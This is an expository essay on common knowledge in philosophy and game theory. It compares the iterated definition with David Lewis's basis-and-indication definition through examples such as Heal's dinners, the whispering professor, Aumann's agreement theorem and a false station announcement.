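# Lewisian and Iterated Common Knowledge: Two Definitions, the Gap Between Them, and What Makes Information Public

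## What makes information public

In philosophy and game theory, a fact is common knowledge in a group when everyone in the group knows it and it is also out in the open among them. Everyone may know a fact that is not out in the open, for instance if each person supposes that nobody else knows it. Philosophers, economists, linguists and computer scientists have used common knowledge to explain how people coordinate, what speakers can take for granted in conversation, and how conventions persist. They disagree about what makes a fact "out in the open". One family of definitions requires that everyone knows the fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Another, which goes back to the philosopher David Lewis's *Convention* (1969), requires a shared state of affairs that gives everyone reason to believe the fact and reason to believe that the others have such reason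 too.

The philosopher Jane Heal (1978) introduced the idea in *Common knowledge* with two examples, each about two people having dinner together. In the first, a man at the next table starts a loud quarrel with his companion. Both diners hear it, and one catches the other's eye and grimaces. In the second, one diner drops a piece of potato and tries to retrieve it inconspicuously, hoping the other has not noticed. The other has noticed but kindly pretends otherwise. Heal calls the quarrel "completely open, public". The potato's fall is not, although both diners know about it.

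Both diners know about the potato at the second dinner, but something is still missing. Heal's diagnosis, which van Ditmarsch, van Eijck and Verbrugge (2009) quote with admiration in *Common Knowledge and Common Belief*, concerns what each diner knows about the other. The clumsy one believes that the companion does not know about the potato, and the companion hopes that the clumsy one does not know otherwise. This is a natural diagnosis, but the dinners also differ in other ways, since the first involves eye contact and a grimace and the second a pretence. The two cases therefore illustrate the notion under discussion without settling what explains the difference between them.

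### The notion and its definitions

Writers use "common knowledge" both for the openness of the quarrel and for various exact definitions, which has caused much confusion. Lederman's survey *Common Knowledge* (2017) separates the two by calling the openness "public information". The exact definitions are attempts to characterise public information, and a definition can be mathematically sound and still describe something other than what the diners have when the shouting starts.

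Both definitions differ from the everyday meaning of "common knowledge." When people say it is common knowledge that Dallas is in Texas, they mean roughly that a typical member of the community knows it. Lederman (2017) points out in *Uncommon Knowledge* that a fact can be common knowledge in this sense even if many people in the community have never heard of it.

His example of publicity in the same paper is two friends who stop to look at a street carnival. Looking at it together makes the carnival public between them. While they watch, one of them privately recalls a carnival from her childhood, and this memory becomes public only when she describes it as they walk away. Peacocke (2002), in *Joint Attention*, describes two parents watching their son's first steps, each aware of the other's attention, with nothing hidden. He then asks what this openness consists in, and whether anyone can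 explain it without metaphors ("open", "out there" and "between us" are all metaphors).

The usual answer has been that public information is common knowledge in the exact sense that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Lederman calls this the Default Position and reports that nearly every discussion starts from it, though few people accept it as it stands. Bozdag and Roy (2025), in *Common Knowledge, Sailboats, and Publicity*, observe that many familiar complaints against the exact definitions are really complaints against equating common knowledge, so defined, with public information. For example, the complaint that finite minds cannot hold infinitely many levels of knowledge does not challenge the mathematics itself, and has force only if one also thinks that finite people share public information and that the mathematics ought to describe what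 they share.

### States, events and levels

The exact definitions use a few tools, which Heal's second dinner is enough to illustrate. Here the clumsy diner is called Anna and her companion Ben. A *state* is a description of how things might be, complete in every respect that matters to the example. Four states are enough, and for each one the table lists the states that each diner cannot rule out when that state is the actual one.

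| State | What happens | Anna cannot rule out | Ben cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing falls | 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1 | The potato falls and Ben misses it | 1, 2 | 0, 1 |
| 2 | The potato falls and Ben sees it | 1, 2 | 2, 3 |
| 3 | The potato falls, Ben sees it, and Anna, unnoticed, catches him looking | 3 | 2, 3 |

An *event* is the set of states in which some proposition is true. "The potato fell" is the event F = {1, 2, 3}. The sets in the last two columns are *information cells*. A person can tell two states apart exactly when they are in different cells. Someone knows an event at a state when the event contains her whole cell at that state, so it is true in every state she considers possible. The *knowledge operator* K_i takes an event and returns the set of states at which person i knows it. Anna always knows whether she dropped something, so K_Anna(F) = {1, 2, 3}. Ben knows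 the potato fell only if he looked, so K_Ben(F) = {2, 3}.

*Mutual knowledge* of F, or mutual knowledge at level 1, is the event that everyone knows F. It contains the states that the two sets share:

M¹(F) = K_Anna(F) ∩ K_Ben(F) = {2, 3}.

This is itself an event, so one can ask who knows it. Level 2 is the event that everyone knows that level 1 holds, and in general

Mⁿ⁺¹(F) = K_Anna(Mⁿ(F)) ∩ K_Ben(Mⁿ(F)).

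Heal's dinner is state 2. Level 1 holds because both diners know about the potato. Level 2 fails because Anna cannot rule out state 1, in which Ben saw nothing. Ben cannot rule out state 3, in which Anna has caught him, which is why Heal describes him as *hoping* that he got away with it.

In state 3 Anna knows that Ben knows, and Ben knows that Anna knows, so level 2 holds. But Ben does not know that she caught him, so level 3 fails, and it would be odd to say that the potato is out in the open. If we add a state in which Ben notices that Anna has caught him, but she doesn't realise that he has noticed, level 3 holds there and level 4 fails. Each further furtive glance adds exactly one level. (Lederman's survey illustrates the same progression with a professor who whispers secrets to her students one at a time.) *Iterated common knowledge* of F is the event that every level holds, M¹(F)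 ∩ M²(F) ∩ M³(F) and so on, and no finite number of glances produces it.

The quarrel can be modelled with two states, one with a quarrel and one without, which both diners can tell apart. Both then know of the quarrel whenever it occurs, so it is a self-evident event. Level 1 is therefore the same event as the quarrel, and so is every higher level. The model reproduces Heal's contrast by assuming that the diners can distinguish the states perfectly and that each knows how the other's information is arranged. Whether anything at a real dinner table meets these assumptions is disputed.

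The higher levels also matter outside etiquette. In *Agreeing to Disagree*, the economist Robert Aumann (1976) proved that if two people start from the same probabilities, their current probabilities for an event must be equal if they are common knowledge between them. He added an example to show that knowing each other's figures is not enough. Four states, α, β, γ and δ, are equally likely, and the event is {α, δ}. The first person cannot tell α from β, or γ from δ. The second can recognise δ but cannot tell the other three apart. If the true state is α, the first gives the event probability 1/2 and the second gives it 1/3, and each knows the other's figure. But the second cannot rule out γ, where the first would not know whether the second's figure was 1/3 or 1. The second therefore does not know that the first knows the second's figure, so level 2 fails, and they disagree although neither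 has made a mistake.

### What the model takes for granted

Representing knowledge with information cells assumes a good deal about what knowledge is like. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) states these assumptions as axioms, and whether the definitions agree depends on which axioms one keeps.

Knowledge is *true*, meaning that if someone knows an event, it occurs. It is *monotone*, meaning that if A cannot occur without B, anyone who knows A also knows B. Monotonicity is a strong assumption, since it implies that a person who knows the axioms of arithmetic also knows every theorem, and real people only approximate this. *Closure under finite conjunction* means that someone who knows A and knows B also knows that both hold.

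*Closure under infinite conjunction* is a further step that extends this to infinite lists. Models that use information cells satisfy it automatically, because a cell that lies inside each of infinitely many events also lies inside their overlap. Other ways of modelling a reasoner do not guarantee it. Standard arithmetic, if consistent, proves of each number that it does not encode a proof of a contradiction, but by Gödel's theorem it never proves the general statement that no number does. Someone whose knowledge worked like that could know of each level that it holds without knowing that all of them hold. Iterated common knowledge is an infinite conjunction of these levels, so whether people who have it also know that they have it depends heavily on this closure property.

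*Introspection* has a positive form (anyone who knows something knows that she knows it) and a negative form (anyone who does not know something knows that she does not know it). The negative form is more doubtful, because a diner who has never considered whether a potato fell does not know that one did, and presumably does not know that she doesn't know. Each person's cells divide the states without overlap, as Anna's and Ben's do, if and only if all these properties hold.

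### Knowledge, belief, certainty, reason

The same construction can be applied to attitudes other than knowledge. Lederman notes in his survey that economists in the 1980s and 1990s tended to say "common knowledge" whichever attitude they were using. *Belief* can be false, so it lacks the first property above. *Certainty*, in the technical sense, is belief with probability 1, and it can be false too. If a dart is equally likely to land anywhere on a board, then for any given point one can be certain that the dart will miss it, but the dart will still hit one of those points.

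*Reason to believe*, the notion in Lewis's definition, differs in kind from all three. Vromen (2023), in *Reasoning with reasons*, describes it as a normative relation between a person and a proposition, whereas knowledge and belief are states of mind. A diner too absorbed in the menu to notice the shouting has excellent reason to believe that there is a quarrel, but may have no belief about it. Bozdag and Roy add that a person can have reason to believe something without having ruled out its opposite. A person can also have reason to believe something false. Vromen records that Lewis conceded in 1978 that the name "common knowledge" was "unfortunate", because what he had defined might be neither knowledge nor true.

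People usually notice that the iterated definition uses an infinite series where Lewis uses a few conditions on a shared situation. But standard versions of the iterated definition are also stated in terms of knowledge, while Lewis's definition is stated in terms of reasons. This second difference complicates any comparison of the two families, because when a case satisfies only one of the definitions, either difference might be responsible, and one has to check which.

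### Where the definitions came from

David Hume argued in 1740 that people who act together need to know what to expect of one another. In 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling made such expectations central to his study of games in which the players simply want to match each other's choices. According to *How inductive inferences can be grounded on salience alone*, Lewis acknowledged these games as his source, though he presented his analysis of convention as following Hume's lines.

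The sociologist Morris Friedell wrote the first mathematical treatment of common knowledge in a 1967 technical report, published as *On the structure of shared awareness* (1969). It models sentences of the form "A thinks B thinks ..." with an algebra of operators. Lewis's *Convention*, also published in 1969, gave the first full philosophical analysis. In 1972 Stephen Schiffer defined the concept by the endless series itself and called it "mutual knowledge", a term that now usually means only level 1. Aumann's 1976 paper brought information cells to economics. Gilbert Harman proposed in 1977 that common knowledge refers to itself, so that people know a fact and know that they are in this very situation, and Jon Barwise made that circular idea precise in 1988. Several of these authors did not know of the others' work. In the dialogue by van Ditmarsch and colleagues, an economist says his profession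 believes Aumann came first, a philosopher says hers believes Lewis did, and a computer scientist produces Friedell's article. *Common Knowledge, Salience and Convention* (Cubitt and Sugden 2003) argues that game theorists took the concept from later writers and so overlooked much of what was distinctive in Lewis.

These definitions leave two questions open. The first, a mathematical one, is under which assumptions about knowledge and reasons they pick out the same facts, and what kind of case satisfies one but not another. The second is whether the quarrel, the carnival and the child's first steps are public because of what the people involved know about each other's minds, or because of the situation they are in together.

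## The iterated definition

Write C(F) for iterated common knowledge of F, the intersection of all the levels M¹(F), M²(F), M³(F) and so on.

Schiffer's definition, as Peacocke sets it out for two people, is an endless list of separate claims about what each of them knows. A and B both know that p, A knows that B knows that p and vice versa, A knows that B knows that A knows that p and vice versa, and so on, with the two names always alternating. For a larger group, "i knows that j knows that ... k knows that p" must be true for every finite string of members, with repetitions allowed.

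The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry proves that the two versions are equivalent. Someone knows a conjunction exactly when she knows each part of it, so K_Ann(K_Ann(F) ∩ K_Bob(F)) splits into K_Ann K_Ann(F) ∩ K_Ann K_Bob(F). For two people, level 2 therefore amounts to four sentences of Schiffer's kind, level 3 to eight, and level m to 2ᵐ. The psychologist Herbert Clark, who does these calculations in *Common ground* (1996), gets 81 sentences for three people at level 4. If whoever knows something also knows that she knows it, a sentence in which the same name appears twice in a row adds nothing, and 24 of the 81 imply the rest. For two people, this leaves only the two sentences at each level in which the names alternate, which are the ones in Schiffer's list.

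Since only truths can be known, each level holds only in states where the previous level holds. With finitely many states, the set of states where a level holds can shrink only finitely often, so from some level on it stays the same. In the model of Anna, Ben and the potato, this happens at level 3, which holds in no state. So in any finite model, some finite level holds in exactly the same states as all the levels together, but no single level works for every model.

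### The whispering professor

The best-known argument that people need more than any finite level uses a series of cases from *Iteration Principles in Epistemology I* (Greco 2015). A professor sets her class a game. Without communicating, each student writes down the name of a US state. If they all write the same one, and it isn't the state they are in, each gets $10. Otherwise nobody gets anything. Before handing out the paper, she tells the class that she grew up in Maine, which is lovely in the fall, so everyone can see that they should write "Maine".

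In the next version, the professor whispers the same words to each student instead of announcing them, and adds that she is telling nobody else. Every student now knows where she grew up, so level 1 holds, but no student has much reason to expect the others to write "Maine". Greco then changes the whisper so that the professor tells each student that she is privately telling everyone about Maine, but that only this student gets to hear that she is telling everyone. Every student now knows that every student knows, which is level 2, but each thinks the others believe that they alone were told. Lederman adds a whisper that tells each student about the previous trick and claims that nobody else knows about it. This gives level 3, and further whispers of the same kind can reach higher levels indefinitely.

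(The professor is lying to her students in all of these. Lederman notes that the lies only make the cases more vivid: one could rewrite the whispers so that students are left unsure about the higher levels instead of mistaken about them.)

If readers are right that Maine is never out in the open in the whispered versions, then no finite level of mutual knowledge is enough to make information public. Clark cites several writers who had hoped to stop at some finite level. Bach and Harnish allowed a whole community three levels and left the higher ones to "spies or deceptive intimates", Kaspar doubted that anyone needs more than four or five, and Harder and Kock put the limit at about six.

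An older series of stories, in Clark and Marshall's *Definite reference and mutual knowledge* (1981), relies less on a feeling of openness. A woman and her friend read in the early edition of the newspaper that the Roxy is showing *A Day at the Races*. The late edition corrects this to *Monkey Business*. Later she asks him whether he has ever seen the movie showing at the Roxy tonight. If only she has read the correction, he will think of the wrong film. Suppose he has read it too and circled it in red, and she has noticed the circle. She now knows that he knows, but he doesn't know that she has seen the late edition, so he may still take her to mean *A Day at the Races*. By the fifth version, she is watching him in a mirror while he watches her notice his red circle. To extend the series, Clark and Marshall take whatever she has to know for her question to succeed, and require that he know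 the counterpart about her and that she know he does. This gives a new condition, and they can then construct a story in which it fails.

The later stories are less convincing than the early ones. Once he knows which film is on, and knows that she knows, he might take her words at face value and understand her correctly. Clark and Marshall allow that a speaker who checked only the fourth condition would seldom go wrong, because when that condition holds, the others nearly always do too. Their stories therefore give good support to the claim that no finite level *guarantees* success, but weaker support to the claim that ordinary success requires every level.

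A puzzle that J. E. Littlewood published in 1953 does not rely on intuitions. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's version, k people at a picnic have barbecue sauce on their faces, and each can see every face but her own. The cook announces that at least one person is messy and says he will keep ringing a bell until the messy people have wiped their faces. Nobody moves for the first k − 1 rings, and all the messy people reach for a napkin at the kth. If there are two, each sees one messy face and knows that if it were the only one, its owner would see only clean faces and wipe her own at the first ring. When neither does, each concludes that her own face is messy too.

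If k diners were messy, and k was at least two, everybody already knew that someone was messy before the cook announced it. This fact was mutual knowledge up to level k − 1, but not at level k. Without the announcement, nobody could have worked out whether her own face was messy. So for any finite level of mutual knowledge, there is a case with enough messy diners that this level is insufficient but an announcement suffices. The diners have to be flawless reasoners who take one another to be flawless, and they need the levels for a particular deduction, which may or may not have much to do with publicity.

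### From "no level is enough" to "all levels together"

Even if the whispers show that no finite level is enough for public information, it doesn't follow that public information requires all the levels. It may not depend on the number of levels at all. Similarly, no number of books is enough to make their owner a librarian, because being a librarian doesn't depend on how many books one owns.

Lederman supplies the missing premise. Whether the professor's origins are public among the students must depend solely on what they know about her origins, what they know about each other's knowledge of her origins, and so on. With this premise, the argument works, at least if we consider only these levels of knowledge. The levels either hold up to some point and stop, or they never stop. The whispers rule out every pattern that stops. The announcement did make Maine public, so publicity must go with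 the pattern that never stops.

The argument can be resisted in two places, and Lederman thinks neither has been discussed enough. One is the claim about the whispers. Suppose someone holds that public information is mutual knowledge at level 4. To reach level 4, the students must understand a very convoluted whisper, believe it, and know that the others understand and believe theirs. We can grant that they believe it, but it is less clear that they understand it. Lederman cites experiments in which people did essentially no better than chance at remembering reports with six nested attitudes. Readers may therefore reasonably doubt that the students reach level 4, and the readers' sense that Maine is still a secret would then fit the level-4 theory. A defender of the theory can add that the contrast with the announcement fades once we really imagine students who follow every word.

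Lederman supports this by pointing out that "public information" is a technical term that philosophers introduced with a few examples like Heal's quarrel. Those examples don't settle how to apply the term to the fourth or fifth whisper, so it is better to ask which way of extending it is most useful in a theory. This seems right, and it makes the series somewhat less convincing. But the worry about understanding applies much better to whispers than to red circles and messy faces, where people learn what others know by looking.

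One could also reject the premise. The whispers may seem secretive because they are confusing or bizarre, since no professor talks like that. In that case, our sense of whether something is out in the open depends on the kind of situation people are in, not on the number of levels. Lederman admits that "unusual" is hardly an informative criterion and that someone would have to say which features of a situation matter. A version with infinitely many whispers also casts doubt on the premise, because every finite level seems to hold and yet Maine may still not be out in the open.

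### Ann, Bob and two consecutive numbers

The levels are easier to follow in an example where nobody talks about what someone else has said. In the first puzzle of van Ditmarsch and Kooi's (2015) puzzle book, somebody whispers two consecutive natural numbers, one to each of two people. Here the two people are Ann and Bob, and both know that Ann always gets the odd number and Bob the even one. The state is the smaller of the two numbers, so at state 5, Ann has heard 5 and Bob has heard 6.

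Ann, hearing 5, can't tell whether Bob has 4 or 6, so she can't distinguish state 4 from state 5. Her cells are {0, 1}, {2, 3}, {4, 5} and so on. Bob's are {0}, {1, 2}, {3, 4} and so on, since if he hears 0, he knows that Ann's number is 1. Let F be the event that the state is not 0, which means that Bob did not hear 0. A person knows F at every state in those of their cells that lie wholly inside F. The next step applies the same test to the resulting set of states.

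| Level | Ann knows the previous event at | Bob knows it at | The level holds at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 3, 4, ... | 1, 2, 3, ... | 2, 3, 4, ... |
| 2 | 2, 3, 4, ... | 3, 4, 5, ... | 3, 4, 5, ... |
| 3 | 4, 5, 6, ... | 3, 4, 5, ... | 4, 5, 6, ... |
| 4 | 4, 5, 6, ... | 5, 6, 7, ... | 5, 6, 7, ... |

Each round removes one state, the lowest one left, because either Ann or Bob cannot tell it from the state below it, which is already excluded. Level m therefore holds at the states from m + 1 up. At state 5, for example, level 4 holds and level 5 fails. Since every state k is removed at level k, C(F) is empty and F is not iterated common knowledge at any state.

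At state 5, Ann has 5, so for all she knows Bob has 4. If he had 4, then for all he knew she would have 3. If she had 3, she would have to allow that he might have 2. If he had 2, he would have to allow that she might have 1, and if she had 1, she would have to allow that he might have 0. So Ann does not know that Bob knows that Ann knows that Bob knows that Ann knows that Bob did not hear 0.

At state 1,000,000 the first 999,999 levels hold, but F is still not common knowledge under the iterated definition. Many people would find it perfectly open between Ann and Bob, who each heard a number around a million, that nobody heard 0. If they are right, then publicity isn't iterated common knowledge. A defender of the Default Position has to reply that it only seems open. The same structure appears in the electronic mail game, with counts of messages, and in arguments from inexact perception,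 with slightly different impressions of length.

If Bob says aloud "I didn't hear 0", state 0 disappears from the model, F is true at every remaining state, and all the levels hold at once. At state 5, Ann learns nothing new about Bob's number from the remark. The model gets this result by deleting state 0 for both of them together, which amounts to assuming that the remark is public without explaining what makes it public.

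### Chains of possibility

Ann's method at state 5, stepping from one possibility to the next, works as a general test. One state is *reachable* from another if a chain of states connects them and each consecutive pair lies in the same cell of someone's partition, possibly a different person's at each step. A fact is iterated common knowledge at a state exactly when it is true at every state reachable from that state.

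If a chain of m steps leads from the actual state to one where F is false, then level m fails at the actual state. The last person in the chain does not know F at the state just before the end. The person before her can't rule out that state, so he does not know that she knows F, and so on back to the start. Conversely, if level m fails, somebody cannot rule out a state at which level m − 1 fails. At that state, somebody cannot rule out another at which level m − 2 fails, and after m steps the chain reaches a state where F is false. The first level that fails is therefore the length of the shortest chain to such a state. The shortest chain from state 5 to state 0 has five steps, so level 5 is the first to fail at state 5.

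Aumann's 1976 definition is equivalent. If we merge the members' cells wherever they overlap, each resulting block contains exactly the states that are reachable from one another. A fact is common knowledge when it is true throughout the block that contains the actual state. At Heal's first dinner, that block contains only the state with the quarrel, so the quarrel is common knowledge. Ann's and Bob's cells overlap in a chain and merge into one block containing every state. They have common knowledge that their numbers are consecutive, which is true in every state, but not of any fact that is true in only some states.

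### Can finite people have it?

A theorist can use this test to settle infinitely many conditions with one search. But Clark thinks that the people in the model could never be in so many states of mind. He writes that the iterated definition "requires an infinitely large mental capacity". He and Marshall had earlier presented the problem as a paradox about time. A speaker would have to check infinitely many conditions, and each check takes a moment, yet people say "the movie showing at the Roxy tonight" within seconds.

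Lederman finds the objection about capacity weak. For every number n greater than zero, he believes that nobody has ever seen Santa Claus exactly n times, and he has no trouble holding these infinitely many beliefs. Schiffer made a similar point in 1972: every philosophy don in Oxford knows that his own maternal grandmother never married Benito Mussolini, though few can have thought about it. On Peacocke's explanation of the example, a don has such a belief if he could infer it from what he already believes.

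Peacocke also points out that this defence works for belief and knowledge but not for perception. Perceiving that something is so requires being in an actual conscious state, and no parent watching a child's first steps is in infinitely many such states. If the parents experience the openness of that moment, as he thinks they do, then that openness cannot consist in an endless series of perceptions of each other's perceptions.

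The Santa Claus reply answers the complaint about the number of beliefs, but it is less clear that it answers the rest of Clark's objection. The beliefs about Santa Claus are all equally simple, and they all follow from the belief that nobody has ever seen him. The levels of common belief get harder to understand as they go up. Lederman asks what the corresponding basic belief would be for common belief, and he leaves the question open.

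Sbardolini (2024), in *Who's afraid of common knowledge?*, proposes a compact definition in which something is common knowledge when everyone knows it and knows that it is common knowledge. Finite minds can grasp this just as they can grasp that a natural number is either 0 or the successor of a natural number, and people who establish that the definition is met have no infinite series of checks to perform. Clark and Marshall had anticipated such a wording and doubted that it would help, since a speaker would still have to make sure of everything it implies. That objection would be fair if people could establish a general claim only by going through its instances, but they conclude that Santa Claus doesn't exist without doing so. They still need some evidence that supports the whole series at once, and a neater definition doesn't provide any.

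Part of the disagreement is over what the series is supposed to describe. Geanakoplos (1992), in *Common Knowledge*, calls common knowledge "the limit of a potentially infinite chain of reasoning about knowledge", and if people had to carry out that reasoning, Clark would be right. Lewis had warned against reading his own series this way, calling it "a chain of implications, not of steps in anyone's actual reasoning". Many authors have settled for a weaker claim than the Default Position, namely that where information is public, people would have every level *if* they were ideal reasoners and had common knowledge that they were. Lederman reports that almost everyone who has written on public information at any length accepts some version of this claim.

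The philosopher Robert Stalnaker turns the objection around in a passage that Lederman quotes. He suggests that we think of beliefs in terms of the possibilities a person leaves open, rather than as sentences stored in the head. On this view, the burden on the mind would come from a series that stops. To believe something up to the sixth iteration but not the seventh, a person would have to represent a situation that differs from the actual one in some absurdly subtle way. In terms of reachability, if level 4 holds and level 5 fails, the shortest chain to a state where the fact is false has five steps, so the model needs at least six states, compared with two for the quarrel.

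Lederman replies that it isn't clear why leaving more possibilities open should take any effort. For all he believes, there might be exactly n creatures living on other planets, for any n, and he leaves these infinitely many possibilities open without strain. Stalnaker could answer that the possibilities about aliens differ only in a number, while his differ in who considers what possible, and that this structure is hard to represent. But Ann and Bob have such a structure without having to represent anything subtle. Each knows one number and the rule that the other's number is next to it. At state 1,000,000, that is enough to give them a series that runs through 999,999 levels and then stops.

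## Lewis's definition: a basis and what it indicates

In the model of Ann and Bob, a remark made aloud removes a state, but the model leaves out what makes the remark public. Lewis starts from such a remark in *Convention*, where he imagines two people, here called Clare and Hugo, who have been talking. Hugo has to leave before they finish their business, so he says he will return to the same place tomorrow. Clare will expect him to return, Hugo will expect her to expect it, and there may be another order or two of such expectations. Lewis wants to explain what in the situation produces these expectations.

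Lewis calls A the state of affairs in which Clare and Hugo have met and have been talking, Hugo must leave early, and he has told Clare that he will return to the same place tomorrow. Lewis then makes three claims about A.

Both of them have reason to believe that A holds, Clare because she heard Hugo speak and Hugo because he spoke. So far, each needs only their own evidence and doesn't have to consider what the other has noticed.

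A also *indicates* to both of them that both have reason to believe that A holds. Roughly, if either of them has reason to believe that A holds, that gives them reason to believe that the other does too. If Clare has reason to believe that Hugo told her something face to face, she thereby has reason to believe that he can tell he did so. If Hugo has reason to believe that he told her while they were talking to each other, he thereby has reason to believe that she could hear it.

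Finally, A indicates to both of them that Hugo will return. A doesn't guarantee this, but people who say they will come back usually do, and he has unfinished business there. Hugo would more naturally base his own expectation on his intention than on having heard himself announce it, but A also gives him a reason to expect that he will return, because he has now given his word and Clare will be waiting.

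Lewis's general definition replaces Clare and Hugo with any group, and Hugo's return with any proposition p. The proposition p is then common knowledge in the group exactly when there is a state of affairs A that holds and meets three conditions:

1. everyone in the group has reason to believe that A holds;
2. A indicates to each member that every member has reason to believe that A holds;
3. A indicates to each member that p.

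Lewis calls any such A a *basis* for common knowledge that p. *Inferring Lewisian Common Knowledge Using Theory of Mind Reasoning* (Cranefield, Srivathsan and Pitt, 2024) reports that Cubitt and Sugden describe a state of affairs that meets conditions 1 and 2 as self-revealing and public. These two conditions concern only how openly A is available to the group. The connection to p comes from what people can conclude from A.

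The whispering professor shows why condition 2 matters. In one version, she whispers to each student that she grew up in Maine and is privately telling everyone so, but that nobody else gets to hear that she is telling everyone. Let A be the fact that she has privately told everyone about Maine. Every student has reason to believe that A holds, because she has just said so, and A indicates to every student that she grew up there. But learning that she told each of the others about Maine doesn't give a student reason to believe that the others know anyone else was told, so A fails condition 2 and is not a basis. When she instead announces it to the class, the state of affairs includes all the students sitting together and hearing her. Anyone with reason to believe that this happened has reason to believe that the others do too.

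### What "thereby" adds

Indication is a relation between three things: a state of affairs, a person and a proposition. The person matters because a ring around the moon may indicate rain to a farmer and nothing at all to a tourist. Write R_i(p) for "i has reason to believe p" and Ind_i(A, p) for "A indicates p to i". Lewis's three conditions then say that, for all members i and j of the group:

R_i(A holds), Ind_i(A, R_j(A holds)), and Ind_i(A, p).

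If A indicates p to someone who has reason to believe that A holds, she has reason to believe p. Lewis calls this a principle of detachment. Ind_i(A, p) therefore implies "if R_i(A holds), then R_i(p)", where "if ... then" is the *material conditional* of elementary logic, which is false only when its first part is true and its second part false. The implication holds only in this direction, so the conditional does not define Ind_i(A, p).

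The other direction fails for two reasons, according to Vromen. First, if someone has no reason to believe that A holds, the conditional is automatically true, so A would indicate everything to her. Vromen does not press this point, since Lewis uses indication only for people who do have reason to believe that A holds. The second reason is more serious. The conditional is also true whenever its second part is true, so A would indicate to Clare every proposition she already has reason to believe, even if it has nothing to do with Hugo.

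This would make the definition of common knowledge too broad. Suppose Clare and Hugo have each read in the newspaper that the bridge is closed, neither has any reason to think that the other has read it, and they are talking about something else. Their conversation meets conditions 1 and 2. If indication were a material conditional, the conversation would also meet condition 3 for the closure, because each of them has reason to believe that the bridge is closed. The closure would then be common knowledge between them, and so would any other fact that both had reason to believe, as soon as they said anything to each other.

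Lewis defines indication in the subjunctive, by what someone *would* have reason to believe if she had reason to believe that A held. The subjunctive alone would let Hugo's promise to return indicate to Clare that the bridge is closed. If she had reason to believe that he made the promise, she would also have reason to believe that the bridge is closed, since she would have read the newspaper anyway. The word "thereby" in the definition rules this out, because it requires that her reason to believe that Hugo made the promise be what gives her reason to believe that the bridge is closed.

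This is hard to capture formally. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry, which follows Peter Vanderschraaf, A leads someone to E if she knows E in every state in which she knows A. This definition handles the bridge example, provided the model includes a state in which Clare hears Hugo but hasn't read the newspaper. But Hugo's remark still counts as leading her to anything she knows in *every* state, such as that seven is a prime number. The entry acknowledges that a model of possible worlds may not be able to capture Lewis's idea adequately here.

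Cubitt and Sugden, whom Vromen quotes, drop possible worlds. They take Lewis to mean that the person endorses some rule of inference from "A holds" to p. Vromen prefers to treat reasons as objects that can have other reasons as parts. If r is Clare's reason to believe that A holds, and s is her reason to believe that A implies Hugo's return, then her reason to believe that he will return is the compound s·r. She has this reason partly through r, because r is part of it.

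It is not clear that this excludes the bridge case. On Vromen's account, A indicates p to Clare when she has a reason to believe "A implies p", where "implies" is the material conditional. A competent reasoner with reason to believe that the bridge is closed could easily infer "if Hugo spoke, the bridge is closed". The step is not automatic, because Vromen's system doesn't assume that people have reason to believe every logical truth, but anyone who took it would have a compound reason that contains r even though r contributes nothing.

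### Inductive standards and background information

Lewis says that what A indicates to someone depends on her "inductive standards and background information". If Clare has already waited in vain for Hugo three times, his words may not indicate to her that he will return. They also will not indicate this if she knows that the building is closed tomorrow. In both cases she has the same evidence that A holds, but different background information.

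Inductive standards govern how people draw conclusions from what they have observed. In an example that Vromen adapts from Lewis, someone has seen many drivers keep right and none keep left, which gives her a reason to believe that nearly all drivers keep right. A person who refused to generalise from past cases would conclude nothing from the same observations.

When people reason by bad standards, it matters whether "reason to believe" is judged by their own standards or by good ones. Cubitt and Sugden say that someone has reason to believe a proposition if it is true within a logic of reasoning that she accepts as a standard. Suppose the gamblers at a roulette table all accept that a long run of red makes black more likely. On this reading, ten reds in a row give them reason to believe that black is due, and since they are all watching the wheel, it can be common knowledge among them,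 in Lewis's sense, that black is due. If "reason to believe" instead means a *good* reason, they have none. Lewis's text ties what A indicates to each person's own standards, which favours the first reading, although that reading fits a little awkwardly with the idea that reasons are normative.

People also need some reason to think that their standards and information are similar. Suppose two members of a sailing club have each learned privately that a red pennant over the clubhouse means the race is off. They stand together looking at one, and each assumes that the other takes it for decoration. Each has reason to believe that the pennant is up. The fact that it is up in front of them both indicates to each that the other has reason to believe it is up, and also indicates to each that the race is off. All three conditions hold, but neither has any reason to believe that the other has reason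 to believe the race is off, and it would be strange to call the cancellation public.

Lewis saw that his three conditions need supplementing to give members reasons to believe things about other people's reasons. He adds what he calls "suitable ancillary premises", chiefly that the members have reason to believe that they share inductive standards and background information. These need only be similar enough for A to indicate the same things to all of them. Lewis leaves these premises out of his definition, but later writers have put them in. The Stanford Encyclopedia's version requires the members to be "symmetric reasoners" with respect to A, and Cranefield and colleagues report that Cubitt and Sugden added a fourth condition, which they found implicit in Lewis's text. The pennant example is a good reason to follow these later writers if the definition is supposed to describe public information.

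### False announcements and unread signs

Suppose a loudspeaker in a railway station announces that the next train to the coast leaves from platform 4. Everyone in the hall hears it and can see that everyone else is listening. But the announcer has misread her sheet, and the train leaves from platform 7. Let A be the state of affairs in which the loudspeaker made this announcement to the whole hall. A holds, and everyone has reason to believe that it holds. A also indicates to everyone that the others have reason to believe A holds, and that the train leaves from platform 4. By Lewis's definition, it is therefore common knowledge in the hall that the train leaves from platform 4, even though it actually leaves from platform 7.

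This cannot be common knowledge on the iterated definition, because nobody can know something false, so even level 1 fails. The difference comes from requiring knowledge, since the passengers may well have *belief* at every level. They can also know that the loudspeaker said "platform 4". Lewis's definition requires A itself to hold, so the announcement must have been made, even if its content is wrong. In Lewis's own example, it can be common knowledge in his sense that Hugo will return, even if Hugo then breaks his leg on the way home and Clare waits alone.

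Indication allows this. Lederman places Lewis's definition in a family of definitions that explain publicity by a shared environment. In the simplest version, some environment obtains, and it *entails* both the public fact and that everyone knows the environment obtains. Anything entailed by an environment that obtains is true, so this version rules out the false announcement. Indication also covers ordinary inductive reasoning, which sometimes leads to false conclusions.

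Reasons can conflict too. In an example Vromen borrows, Richard Nixon's being a Quaker is a reason to believe he was a pacifist, and his being a Republican is a reason to believe he was not. Suppose the departure board in the station hall shows platform 7 while a loudspeaker announcement gives platform 4. If people can have reason to believe each of two contradictory propositions, as Vromen thinks, the passengers may have common knowledge, in Lewis's sense, of both. Cubitt and Sugden avoid this by requiring each person's scheme of reasoning to be consistent, a requirement Vromen counts as a drawback of their account.

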